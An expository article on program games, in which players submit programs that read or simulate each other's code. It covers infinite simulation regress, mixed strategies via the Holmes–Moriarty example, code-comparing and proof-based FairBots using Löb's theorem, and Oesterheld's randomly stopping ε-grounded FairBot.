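# When players in a game simulate each other: the infinite regress, random stopping and reflective oracles

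## What goes wrong when two players simulate each other

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a penalty kick, for example, the goalkeeper has to guess where the ball will go, while the kicker guesses where the goalkeeper will dive. One way to predict another player's decision is to simulate them by running their decision procedure, or a copy of it, and observing the result. People can do this only loosely, by putting themselves in someone else's place, but a computer program can do it exactly if it has the other program's code.

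Simulation works well as long as only one player does it. When both players simulate each other, the simulations may never end, or there may be no correct forecast. These are separate problems, though people often confuse them, and both occur even in games where each player has only two actions.

### Two small games

A normal-form game consists of a list of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose without seeing each other's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each either cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (the row player's comes first):

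| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff given what the others do. If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore the best response whatever the other does, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. Both players would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation, but neither can achieve it by changing only their own action.

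In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The second player pays the first a dollar if the coins match, and the first pays the second a dollar if they differ. No pair of definite actions is an equilibrium, because in each of the four possible outcomes the loser would have won by switching.

Matching pennies does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions (called a stochastic policy in reinforcement learning). Suppose the second player shows heads with probability q. The first player then expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 dollars from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If q is above one half, heads is better for the first player, so the second player should show heads less often. If q is below one half, tails is better, so the second player should show tails less often. The first player does equally well with heads and tails only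 at q = 1/2, where the second player no longer has this reason to change. The same calculation for the other player shows that the first player should also show heads with probability one half. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

### Players that submit programs

Theorists study simulation precisely using program games, in which each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action, and the original table then gives the payoffs. A Nash equilibrium of a program game is called a program equilibrium, a term Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea back to the 1980s through work by J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee.

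The rules have to cover programs that run forever and output nothing, a case that never arises in an ordinary game. They can ban such programs or set a default action that counts as the player's move when the program gives no answer.

A program that wants to know "what will my opponent do against me?" must hand its own code to the simulated opponent, since the opponent's program takes that code as input. So it needs its own text, and at first sight it cannot have it. A program that stored a complete quotation of itself would have to be longer than itself. The way out is a trick called quining, and it works even in English:

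*Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the instruction itself. The quoted part is only half of the text, and the unquoted half contains directions for rebuilding the whole from it. A program can rebuild its own text in the same way and pass it to a simulator instead of printing it. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, generalizes this. For any computable procedure that takes a program's text as one of its inputs, there is a program that behaves exactly like that procedure run on the program's own text. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the theorem to justify pairs of programs that each have access to the other's code. This kind of self-reference is therefore harmless, and the problem with mutual simulation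 must have another source.

### Non-termination: a loop with no first answer

Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma submits a program called Copy, which runs the opponent's program with Copy's own code as input and returns whatever action comes back. Copy cooperates against a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. Whenever it returns an action against a deterministic opponent, it matches the opponent's action, so its owner never gets the payoff of 0 and the other player has a reason to submit a cooperative program.

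If both players submit Copy, the row player's program begins by running the column player's program, which begins by running the row player's program, and so on. Each call needs a result from the next one before it can return, and no call produces a result by itself, so neither program ever chooses an action. A faster computer would only make more calls in the same time. Barasz and colleagues, who want programs that cooperate with more than exact copies of themselves, set plain simulation aside for this reason.

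Two copies of Copy loop forever even though consistent answers exist. The code requires each program's action to equal the other's, which holds if both cooperate or if both defect. An assignment of actions that is consistent in this way is called a fixed point. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player and mutual defection is worth 1, but the code gives no starting point from which a computation could reach either. Barasz and colleagues point out that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none.

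### Contradiction: a forecast that defeats itself

In matching pennies, the first player's program simulates the second player's and shows the same side of the coin, while the second player's program simulates the first player's and shows the opposite side. These programs loop forever. Fallenstein and colleagues consider what would happen if each program instead received a correct forecast of the other's move. If the first player is going to show heads, the second player foresees this and shows tails. The first player foresees that and shows tails, which contradicts the assumption. Starting from tails leads to the same kind of contradiction. So there is no pair of definite moves for which both players predict correctly and act on their predictions.

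Under the default rule, programs can run forever without causing a contradiction. If defection is the default in the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of Copy run forever, the rules enter "defect" for both, and each player's action is a best response to the other's. More generally, if the default actions together form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, each player has a program that makes a best response to every deterministic program the opponent could submit. It simulates the opponent and responds optimally if the simulation returns an action. If the simulation never returns, neither program does, so both players take their default actions, which are best responses to each other.

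In matching pennies, the default rule only decides who loses when the two simulating programs run forever. If heads is the default for both players, the coins match and the second player loses, while the first player loses if the defaults differ. Whichever defaults the rules fix, one player has no program that always makes a best response. Suppose the defaults match and the first player submits the simulate-and-match program. If the second player's program returns an answer against it, the first player's program matches that answer. If the second player's program returns nothing, neither does the first player's, and the defaults match, so the second player loses either way.

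This is why it helps to distinguish the two failures when judging remedies. Programs that stop simulating at random avoid the endless loop. Reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that use the same device, are meant to resolve the contradiction as well.

More computing power doesn't remove the contradiction, because the argument doesn't depend on how the players obtain their forecasts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever end. A halting oracle is a hypothetical outside device that answers such questions correctly, and a program that can consult an outside device is called an oracle machine. A halting oracle may seem at first to help the players, since a player who had one could check whether a simulation would finish before starting it.

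Fallenstein and colleagues explain why giving both players a halting oracle does not, in general, let them predict each other. The oracle answers questions about ordinary programs, but each player's opponent is now an oracle machine, and the oracle gives no general answer about those. An oracle machine can't predict all other oracle machines either. Suppose that a machine P correctly predicted the output of every oracle machine. One could then write an oracle machine that runs P on its own code and does the opposite of what P predicts, so P would be wrong about it. A more powerful oracle could cover machines that use the halting oracle, and a player with it could predict players with the weaker one, but two players with the more powerful oracle still could not in general predict each other.

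In matching pennies, the second player wins by choosing the opposite of what the first player chooses, so it has an ordinary reason to do the opposite of what the first player forecasts. In most of computability theory, a program that does the opposite of its forecast is an artificial construction written for a proof.

### Holmes, Moriarty and the answer of 1944

Economists met this problem before there were computers to run the simulations. *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and Theory of Games* (Sakai, 2021) traces it through the career of Oskar Morgenstern, an economist in Vienna who was fond of detective stories. In Arthur Conan Doyle's "The Final Problem" (1893), Sherlock Holmes takes a train from London to Dover to escape to the Continent. As the train pulls out, he sees his enemy, Professor Moriarty, on the platform. Moriarty can hire a special train and overtake him. Holmes can ride on to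 Dover or get off at Canterbury, the only stop on the way, and Moriarty has the same choice. If they get off at the same station, Moriarty kills Holmes.

Morgenstern used the story in a book on economic forecasting in 1928 and again in an article on perfect foresight in 1935. He was criticizing the assumption, common in theories of how all markets reach equilibrium together, that everyone foresees the future correctly. To do so, people would have to predict each other's predictions. Holmes must work out what Moriarty expects, which depends on what Moriarty thinks Holmes expects. Morgenstern saw no way for either man to win by thinking one step further than the other.

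Following each player's best response shows why. If Moriarty goes to Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury, so should Moriarty. In that case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and then Moriarty should go to Dover too, so the reasoning returns to its start every four steps. Morgenstern's chain is endless, like the calls between two copies of Copy, but cutting it short would not solve the problem, because the next step of reasoning would overturn whatever choice it stopped at.

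In 1935, on Sakai's account, the mathematician Eduard Čech pointed Morgenstern to a paper on parlour games that John von Neumann had published in 1928. Morgenstern and von Neumann got to know each other at Princeton in 1939, and in 1944 they published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, in which the train journey appears once more, now with numbers. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reprints the table from the book. The entries are payoffs to Moriarty, and Holmes tries to keep them low:

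| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes stops at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Catching Holmes at either station is worth 100 to Moriarty. If Moriarty goes on to Dover while Holmes gets off at Canterbury, Holmes is alive but still in England, and the book scores that as 0. If Holmes reaches Dover alone, he escapes completely, and Moriarty's payoff is −50.

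Let Moriarty go to Dover with probability p. If Holmes goes to Dover, Moriarty expects 100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50. If Holmes stops at Canterbury, Moriarty expects 100(1 − p) = 100 − 100p. Holmes will pick whichever gives Moriarty less, so Moriarty does best by choosing p so that the two are equal. That gives 250p = 150, hence p = 3/5, and an expected payoff of 40. Now let Holmes stop at Canterbury with probability q. Moriarty expects 100(1 − q) from going to Dover and 100q − 50(1 − q) = 150q − 50 from stopping at Canterbury. These are equal at q = 3/5, where both are 40.

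This number is the value of the game. In a two-person zero-sum game, each player's gain is the other's loss. Karlin and Peres (2015) explain in *Game Theory, Alive* that one player can guarantee an expected gain of at least the value, and the other can guarantee an expected loss of at most the value, even if each knows the other's strategy. That last condition makes the solution relevant to players who can read each other's code. If Holmes knows that Moriarty is going to Dover, Moriarty gets 0. If Holmes knows that he is going to Canterbury, Moriarty gets −50. If Holmes knows only that Moriarty will go to Dover with probability 3/5, Moriarty still expects 40. A player can therefore reveal a mixed strategy like this one without lowering the expected payoff it guarantees, as long as the outcome of the random draw stays secret.

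The probabilities don't determine the result of any single journey. Moriarty catches Holmes with probability 2 × 3/5 × 2/5 = 48%. With probability 36% he goes on to Dover while Holmes gets off safely at Canterbury, as in Doyle's story, and with probability 16% Holmes reaches the Continent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote in a footnote that Holmes was as good as 48% dead when his train left Victoria. Carter objects that nobody is ever 48% dead. The figure gives the odds before the journey, after which Holmes is either alive or dead. The phrase could be a joke, but Carter has better evidence of a mistake. The same footnote refers to Morgenstern's 1928 suggestion that the trip was unnecessary because the loser could be determined before it began. Under mixed strategies the loser can't be determined in advance, so Holmes would be foolish to concede at the station.

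### What mixed strategies leave open

The 1944 answer removes the contradiction by changing what counts as a correct forecast. In matching pennies, each player forecasts that the other will show heads with probability one half. Given that forecast, heads and tails are equally good choices, so neither player has a reason to act in a way that makes the forecast false. The forecasts are consistent with each other and with what the players do. The theory doesn't explain how the players would come to hold them.

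Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, pressed this point by treating each player as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Before play, the machines exchange Gödel numbers, whole numbers that encode their complete descriptions. A universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine from its description, can then reproduce its opponent's behaviour step by step. But according to Binmore, it cannot predict its opponents perfectly while also taking part in the game, and he concluded that perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal.

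Taken literally, that is too strong, since a machine can easily predict and play against an opponent that always shows heads. As a claim about all possible opponents it holds, because some opponents base their action on the machine's own action, so a machine that acts on its forecast changes what it is forecasting. Binmore also rejected the easy solution of assuming that the opponent is a twin, which leaves a player with no plan for other opponents. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he insisted that a rational player must be able to deal with opponents who reason differently and to exploit those who play badly.

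If each program tries to find the equilibrium probabilities by running the other's code many times and counting how often heads comes up, every trial run starts another batch of trial runs, which leads to the same endless loop.

A program could instead ignore the opponent's code and compute an equilibrium from the payoff table. This is practical for small games, but no algorithm can do it for every finite game with computable payoffs. Prasad (2009) shows this in *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games*, along with the fact that every such game has an equilibrium in which all players use computable strategies. The difficulty arises because payoffs can be real numbers that a program can only approximate digit by digit. When the payoffs are fractions, algorithms can find an equilibrium for any finite game.

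The larger objection to computing from the table is that an equilibrium is a set of strategies that are best responses to each other, while a player in a program game faces one particular opponent, whose program may not be playing its part of any equilibrium. Even when the opponent does play its part, the equilibrium gives the player no positive reason to play its own. If Holmes stops at Canterbury with probability 3/5, Moriarty expects 40 from either station, so he might as well go to Dover every time. The only reason for Moriarty to keep to his own 3/5 is that Holmes could exploit any other probability.

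The difficulty remains even when the players have time to observe each other. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes the same recursion in games that go on forever. Each player must hold beliefs about the others' strategies, which presumably depend on the others' reasoning about that player.

Fallenstein and colleagues trace the gap to the way game theorists set up their problems. A normal-form game begins with a list of players, whom the theory treats differently from everything else. A player can in principle predict the weather by calculating from the laws it follows, but the theory represents an opponent by a probability distribution, chosen so that all the players' strategies are consistent with one another. In the real world, both the opponent and the player trying to predict it are physical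 objects like any other. Mixed strategies describe forecasts that would hold up if both players had them, but they don't show how a program that is itself part of the world could arrive at those forecasts.

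## Stopping without randomness: depth limits, time limits, code comparison and proof

Two copies of Copy run forever because every simulation starts another one. A program can prevent this without using random numbers. It can stop after a set number of simulations or when a time limit is reached. It can also avoid running the opponent's program, and instead compare code or search for a proof of what the opponent will do.

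### A limit on depth

Let FairBot₀ be a program that always cooperates. For every whole number k above zero, let FairBotₖ simulate the opponent's program playing against FairBotₖ₋₁ and copy the opponent's move. The number k has to be part of the code, because code is the only input a program can give the opponent it simulates.

Two copies of FairBot₂ finish quickly. Each copy's move depends on what FairBot₂ does against FairBot₁, which depends on what FairBot₁ does against FairBot₁. That depends on what FairBot₁ does against FairBot₀, which depends on what FairBot₀ does against itself. FairBot₀ cooperates and every program in the chain copies that answer, so both players get 3. The chain also ends in cooperation if the players choose different values of k.

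Suppose the second player submits a program that cooperates with FairBot₁ and defects against everything else. FairBot₂ runs this program against FairBot₁, observes cooperation and cooperates. But the real opponent is playing FairBot₂, so it defects and gets 5, while FairBot₂'s owner gets 0. The same trick works against FairBotₖ for every k above zero, because FairBotₖ correctly predicts how the opponent would treat FairBotₖ₋₁, but the opponent is playing FairBotₖ. Copy avoided this mistake by simulating the opponent against Copy's own code, which is also why it looped.

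Raising k doesn't help, because FairBotₖ's action depends only on what the opponent does against FairBotₖ₋₁. An opponent that reads k in the code can therefore defect against FairBotₖ without losing FairBotₖ's cooperation, so two copies of FairBotₖ are never a program equilibrium.

### A limit on time

A program can give its own code to the simulated opponent and still be sure to finish if it limits the simulation's running time. For example, TimedCopy simulates the opponent's program playing against TimedCopy for up to 1,000 steps. If the simulation returns an action in that time, TimedCopy copies it, and otherwise it defects. Like Copy, it never cooperates with a deterministic opponent that defects against it.

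But two copies of TimedCopy always defect. Both run the same code on the same input, so both take the same number of steps, say t. To finish its simulation, a copy would have to work through all t steps of the other copy and then do a little more work to return the answer. That would take more than t steps, so neither simulation can finish. Each copy reaches its limit of 1,000 steps and defects. Raising the limit to a million steps would only delay this.

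Unequal limits don't help either. If one program allows 1,000 steps and the other a million, the first times out and defects, and the second simulates this and defects too. If the programs cooperated after a timeout instead, two copies would cooperate, but an opponent could deliberately use up the 1,000 steps and then defect.

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) reduces players' payoffs as their programs run longer, instead of setting a limit. If a player's program takes t steps, the player's payoff is multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly below 1. A player whose program never answers gets zero. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹², so a billion steps would reduce the payoff by about 0.1%, and a trillion steps by about 63%. If both players submit Copy, each gets zero, though either could get almost 1 by defecting at once. Discounting gives players a reason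 to avoid programs that run forever, but it doesn't make mutual simulation end. Fortnow's equilibrium programs compare code first and simulate the opponent only if the comparison fails.

### Programs that cooperate with exact copies

The simplest code-comparing program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It doesn't run the opponent, so no regress can start. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) bases it on von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot.

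If both players submit CliqueBot, both get 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate, even though they play the prisoner's dilemma only once.

Tennenholtz extends this to all finite games with a folk theorem. A folk theorem is a result showing that a wide range of payoffs can occur in equilibrium, usually in a repeated game. The range depends on each player's minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, the payoff from mutual defection. Tennenholtz proves that a set of payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium if and only if some combination of mixed strategies produces it and every player gets at least their minimax payoff.

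In the proof, all players submit the same program. It contains a mixed strategy for each player to use if everyone complies and, for each player, the strategies the others can use to hold that player to the minimax payoff. When the program runs, it compares every other player's code with its own. If all the codes match, it plays its agreed strategy. If one player's code differs, it plays its part in holding that player to the minimax payoff. The agreed strategies already give each player at least that much, so nobody gains by switching to another program.

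The theorem covers very unequal agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma, the row player's program could always cooperate while the column player's cooperates with probability one half. The row player then expects 1.5 and the column player 4. The row player would prefer mutual cooperation, but if it deviates from the agreement, the column player defects and the row player gets at most 1. The theorem doesn't determine which of the many equilibria the players should choose, and they must agree on one, down to the text of the program, before they submit anything.

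Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops so that every program returns an action. Fortnow allows arbitrary programs and gets more possible payoffs by letting the players coordinate their random choices. Each player puts a random string of bits in their program's code, and the programs combine the two strings to pick a pair of actions. With one bit each, for example, the programs could make only the row player defect if the bits match and only the column player defect if they differ. Each player's expected payoff is then 2.5. Neither player can change the odds by choosing their own bit non-randomly, because the other's bit is random.

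The weakness of exact comparison is that any difference in code causes defection, even one that doesn't affect how the program runs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy, or translating it from C++ into Python, is enough to make both programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, imagine two communities that each invent a slightly different CliqueBot, so members of one community defect against members of the other.

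A CliqueBot could carry a list of other programs to cooperate with. Barasz and colleagues object that people would have to do all the work of deciding which programs belong on the list, and that the program still couldn't judge an opponent it had never seen. A looser comparison is easy to fool. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament of programs that could read each other's code. Many entrants looked for a string that by itself meant "I will cooperate with you". Unless such a string also controls what the program does, anyone can paste it into a program that defects.

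### Proving that the opponent will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues want a program that responds to what the opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It has no depth counter. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs, so a claim such as "this program cooperates when it receives this input" can be written as a claim about numbers.

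A proof can establish what a program does without tracing each step, just as one can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without checking every pair. When FairBot meets FairBot, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, as they do for two copies of Copy. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

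Write □A for "there is a proof of A". Löb's theorem states that if the axioms prove □A → A, meaning "if A is provable, then A is true", they also prove A itself. Now take two FairBots, and let A be the claim that the first cooperates with the second and B the claim that the second cooperates with the first. The argument runs as follows:

1. By the first program's code, □B → A. By the second program's code, □A → B.
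2. So if A and B are both provable, both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".

So a proof that both programs cooperate exists. Both programs find what they are looking for, and both cooperate.

Step 5 may look like a trick, since Löb's theorem turns an "if" into a fact. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) explain it in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* with a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "If Ψ is provable, then both programs cooperate", which can be written in arithmetic using a technique related to quining. Suppose that Ψ is provable. Then the axioms also prove that Ψ is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that they can describe. Together, Ψ and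 the provability of Ψ imply cooperation, so cooperation is provable. By step 4, if cooperation is provable, both programs cooperate. We have now shown that if Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate. This statement is Ψ itself, so the reasoning so far is a proof of Ψ. Therefore Ψ is provable, and both programs cooperate.

The same reasoning would prove any claim if step 4 were always available, but for most claims it isn't. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If we could prove from the axioms that "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", we could prove the hypothesis itself. For two FairBots, the implication holds because the programs are built to cooperate when they find the proof.

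It also matters which action requires a proof. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other when they can search through long enough proofs, by the same argument as before with "defect" in place of "cooperate". This happens even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot and never defects against an opponent that cooperates.

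If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so no opponent can get more than 3 against it. Two FairBots get 3 each when they play each other, so they form a program equilibrium. Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some versions that use different axioms.

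FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and gets 3, although it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against the program that always cooperates.

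The additional proof needs a stronger set of axioms. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because there is no proof that the defector cooperates. Showing this requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because an inconsistent system would prove every statement. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. PrudentBot therefore adds the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom when it checks how the opponent treats a defector.

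### When proofs have a maximum length

The FairBot in this argument can search through proofs of any length. No real computer can do that, because the search would never end if no proof existed. Critch therefore limits FairBot to proofs of at most k characters. This bounded FairBot checks every text up to that length, cooperates if one of them proves that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. When k is tiny, it defects even against a program that always cooperates, because the proof that the program cooperates is longer than k characters.

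When k is large, two bounded FairBots cooperate with each other, though almost everyone expects them to defect. The argument for defection is that each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Such a proof would apparently have to show that the other program finds a proof that the first program finds a proof, and so on without end. No finite text could contain that, so both searches should fail. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, himself included, at first either got the question wrong or reached the right answer by an invalid argument. In later informal polls at talks, Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science students and faculty members. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% predicted defection.

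A proof about the search needs only the fact that if a short enough proof of cooperation exists, the program will find it and cooperate. It doesn't have to contain a copy of the search. The rest of the proof relies on a self-referential sentence of finite length.

Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that the proof fits within the limit. Let p(k) be a claim about the number k. Suppose the axioms prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, the axioms also prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. When proofs can describe other proofs efficiently, "fast enough" means faster than any multiple of the logarithm of k. For two bounded FairBots, p(k) is the claim that they cooperate and f(k) is k itself, which grows fast enough.

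The logarithm comes from the length of k in binary. A million takes 20 binary digits and a billion takes 30. One general proof of fixed length covers every k above the threshold, and applying it to a particular k takes little more than the space to write k down. The maximum length therefore grows much faster than the proof that has to fit within it.

Critch shows that two different programs also cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both allow long enough proofs. The theorem guarantees that a sufficient length exists but does not give its value. Critch and colleagues list a general method for finding the required lengths as an open problem.

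### Where proof search fails

Checking every text in alphabetical order would take far too long. An alphabet of 50 characters gives about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of length 100, and real proofs are much longer. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. That works when the programmers know in advance which opponent to expect, but the program then no longer does the reasoning, which is what Barasz and colleagues disliked about lists of approved opponents. For unfamiliar opponents, Critch and colleagues rely on software that searches for proofs more efficiently. In 2022 they conjectured that two such programs could reach cooperation on an ordinary computer, but left building them to others.

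Randomness in the opponent is less of an obstacle. Critch and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. If q is 0.9, two copies with a large enough proof limit cooperate with each other at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random draws are independent.

Proof search can't remove the contradiction in matching pennies. If each player's program looks for a proof of the other's move and acts on it, and the axioms prove only true statements, at least one program finds no proof and has to choose its move without a prediction.

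Even in the prisoner's dilemma, FairBot cooperates only if it can prove within its limit that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects against a reliable cooperator whose code is too tangled to analyse. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives players who want cooperation a reason to write programs that others can understand. But some useful programs may be impossible to write that way. A large neural network computes its output from a huge number of values learned in training, and Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about what it will do may be difficult or impossible. Running such a program is much easier, so they return to simulation and build on the ε-grounded FairBot from *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018). This bot ends the regress by sometimes cooperating without running its opponent.

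## Random stopping with two players

Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot adds one line to Copy, the program that simulates its opponent and returns the same action. It receives the opponent's code as input, has access to its own code, and runs as follows:

1. With probability ε, cooperate and stop.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program with ε-grounded FairBot's code as input and return whatever action comes back.

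The programmer chooses ε, usually a small number such as 0.05. The first line, which Copy lacks, "grounds" the program by giving an answer that doesn't depend on any other answer.

### Why the simulations end

Suppose both players submit ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05. The first player's program draws a random number and has a 5% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs the second player's program, which does the same in turn. The chain goes past n calls only if none of the first n calls stops it. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, although an endless chain is possible in principle, just as a fair coin could always land heads.

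The average length of a chain is the sum of the probabilities that each call takes place. The first call always takes place, the second does with probability 1 − ε, the third with probability (1 − ε)², and so on. The sum is 1/ε, which is 20 calls for ε = 0.05. One of the 20 is the real program and the other 19 are simulations. Just over half of chains end within 14 calls, about 36% go past 20, and about 0.6% go past 100. The second player's program runs a separate chain, so the whole game takes 40 calls on average.

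The last call in each chain cooperates and every earlier call copies it, so both players always cooperate. The value of ε affects only how long they take.

Only one of the two programs needs to be grounded for the chain of calls to end. If ε-grounded FairBot plays Copy, the two programs still call each other in turn, and every second call has a 5% chance of ending the chain. The average length is 39 calls if the grounded program goes first and 40 if Copy does. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) therefore allows the players to choose different values of ε and requires only that at least one of them be above zero.

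The random draw also removes the weakness of FairBotₖ, whose depth counter let an opponent cooperate in simulations but defect in the real game. ε-grounded FairBot gives the simulated opponent the same input that the real opponent receives, so the opponent's program can't distinguish a simulation from the real game and cooperates with the same probability in both. Cooper and colleagues compare a later version of the program to a repeated game that may end after any round, because players in such a game don't know which round is the last.

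The real and simulated runs use separate random numbers, so an opponent that cooperates half the time may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game. When ε-grounded FairBot simulates its opponent, it gets only one sample of the opponent's possible behavior.

### How small ε has to be

For two ε-grounded FairBots to be a program equilibrium, neither player must be able to gain by submitting something else. Take the payoffs from before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. Let q be the probability that the opponent's program cooperates when it receives ε-grounded FairBot's code. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability

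p = ε + (1 − ε)q,

because it either cooperates at once or copies a simulated run. The opponent's expected payoff is 3qp + 5(1 − q)p + (1 − q)(1 − p). Substituting for p gives

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

Full cooperation (q = 1) gives 3 and plain defection (q = 0) gives 1 + 4ε, so plain defection is no better than cooperation if ε is at most 1/2. But the opponent can also randomise, which makes the condition stricter.

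Suppose an opponent that always cooperates starts to defect with a small probability x. When it defects in the real game, it gets 5 instead of 3, so it gains about 2x on average. When it defects in the simulation, ε-grounded FairBot defects in the real game and the opponent gets 0 instead of 3, so it loses about 3(1 − ε)x on average. The opponent gains nothing from occasional defection only if 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), so ε must be at most 1/3. Because the opponent's payoff curves downwards as x increases, it also gains nothing from defecting with any higher probability when this condition holds.

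With ε = 0.05, the opponent's expected payoff is 1.2 if it always defects, about 2.34 if it cooperates half the time, and 3 if it always cooperates. With ε = 0.4, always defecting gives only 2.6, but cooperating with probability 5/6 gives slightly more than 3. The two ε-grounded FairBots would still cooperate with each other but would no longer be in equilibrium.

The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. In the 2022 note, Oesterheld uses 4 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator and allows any ε up to 2/3. With that payoff, defecting gains a player exactly 1 whatever the other player does, so the formula is linear and randomising has no special advantage. If the payoff were 7, no positive ε would work, because occasional defection would gain 4x and lose less than 3x. Similarly, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoff of 7, players who take turns exploiting each other average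 3.5 per round, which is more than they would get by cooperating.

These calculations assume that the opponent's program returns an action. If it can run forever, the rules need a default action. When that default is defection, an opponent that runs forever against ε-grounded FairBot earns 1 + 4ε, the same as one that returns defection.

### Tit for tat within a single game

Tit for tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Oesterheld describes ε-grounded FairBot as a version of this strategy for a game played only once. The call that stops without simulating is like the first round, because it has no earlier move to react to. Each call outside it is like a later round, and the real action corresponds to the last round.

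The numbers match if the repeated game continues after each round with probability 1 − ε. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games*, which uses the same payoffs, gives the expected number of rounds as 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the probability of continuing. With δ = 0.95 that is 20 rounds, the same as the average number of calls. A player who always defects against tit for tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 19 expected rounds, for an expected total of 24. Dividing by 20 gives 1.2, which is also a defector's expected payoff against ε-grounded FairBot.

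The limit of 1/3 on ε applies in the repeated game as well as the program game. A player who defects against tit for tat once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 in that round. With probability 1 − ε there is another round, in which tit for tat defects and the player gets 0 instead of 3. The player therefore has no incentive to deviate in this way if 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), which means ε ≤ 1/3.

In a repeated game, the fear of losing future payoffs keeps players cooperating. The program game has no future payoffs, since only the real actions earn payoffs. Defection is deterred because a program that defects would also defect when ε-grounded FairBot simulates it, and FairBot bases its real action on the simulation's result.

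### Other strategies as programs

Oesterheld generalises the method to other two-player games. Let π be a repeated-game strategy that consists of an opening move and a response to each possible move by the opponent in the previous round. Either part may be random. The ε-grounded πBot makes π's opening move with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against the πBot's own code and gives π's response to the simulated move. ε-grounded FairBot is the case where π is tit for tat.

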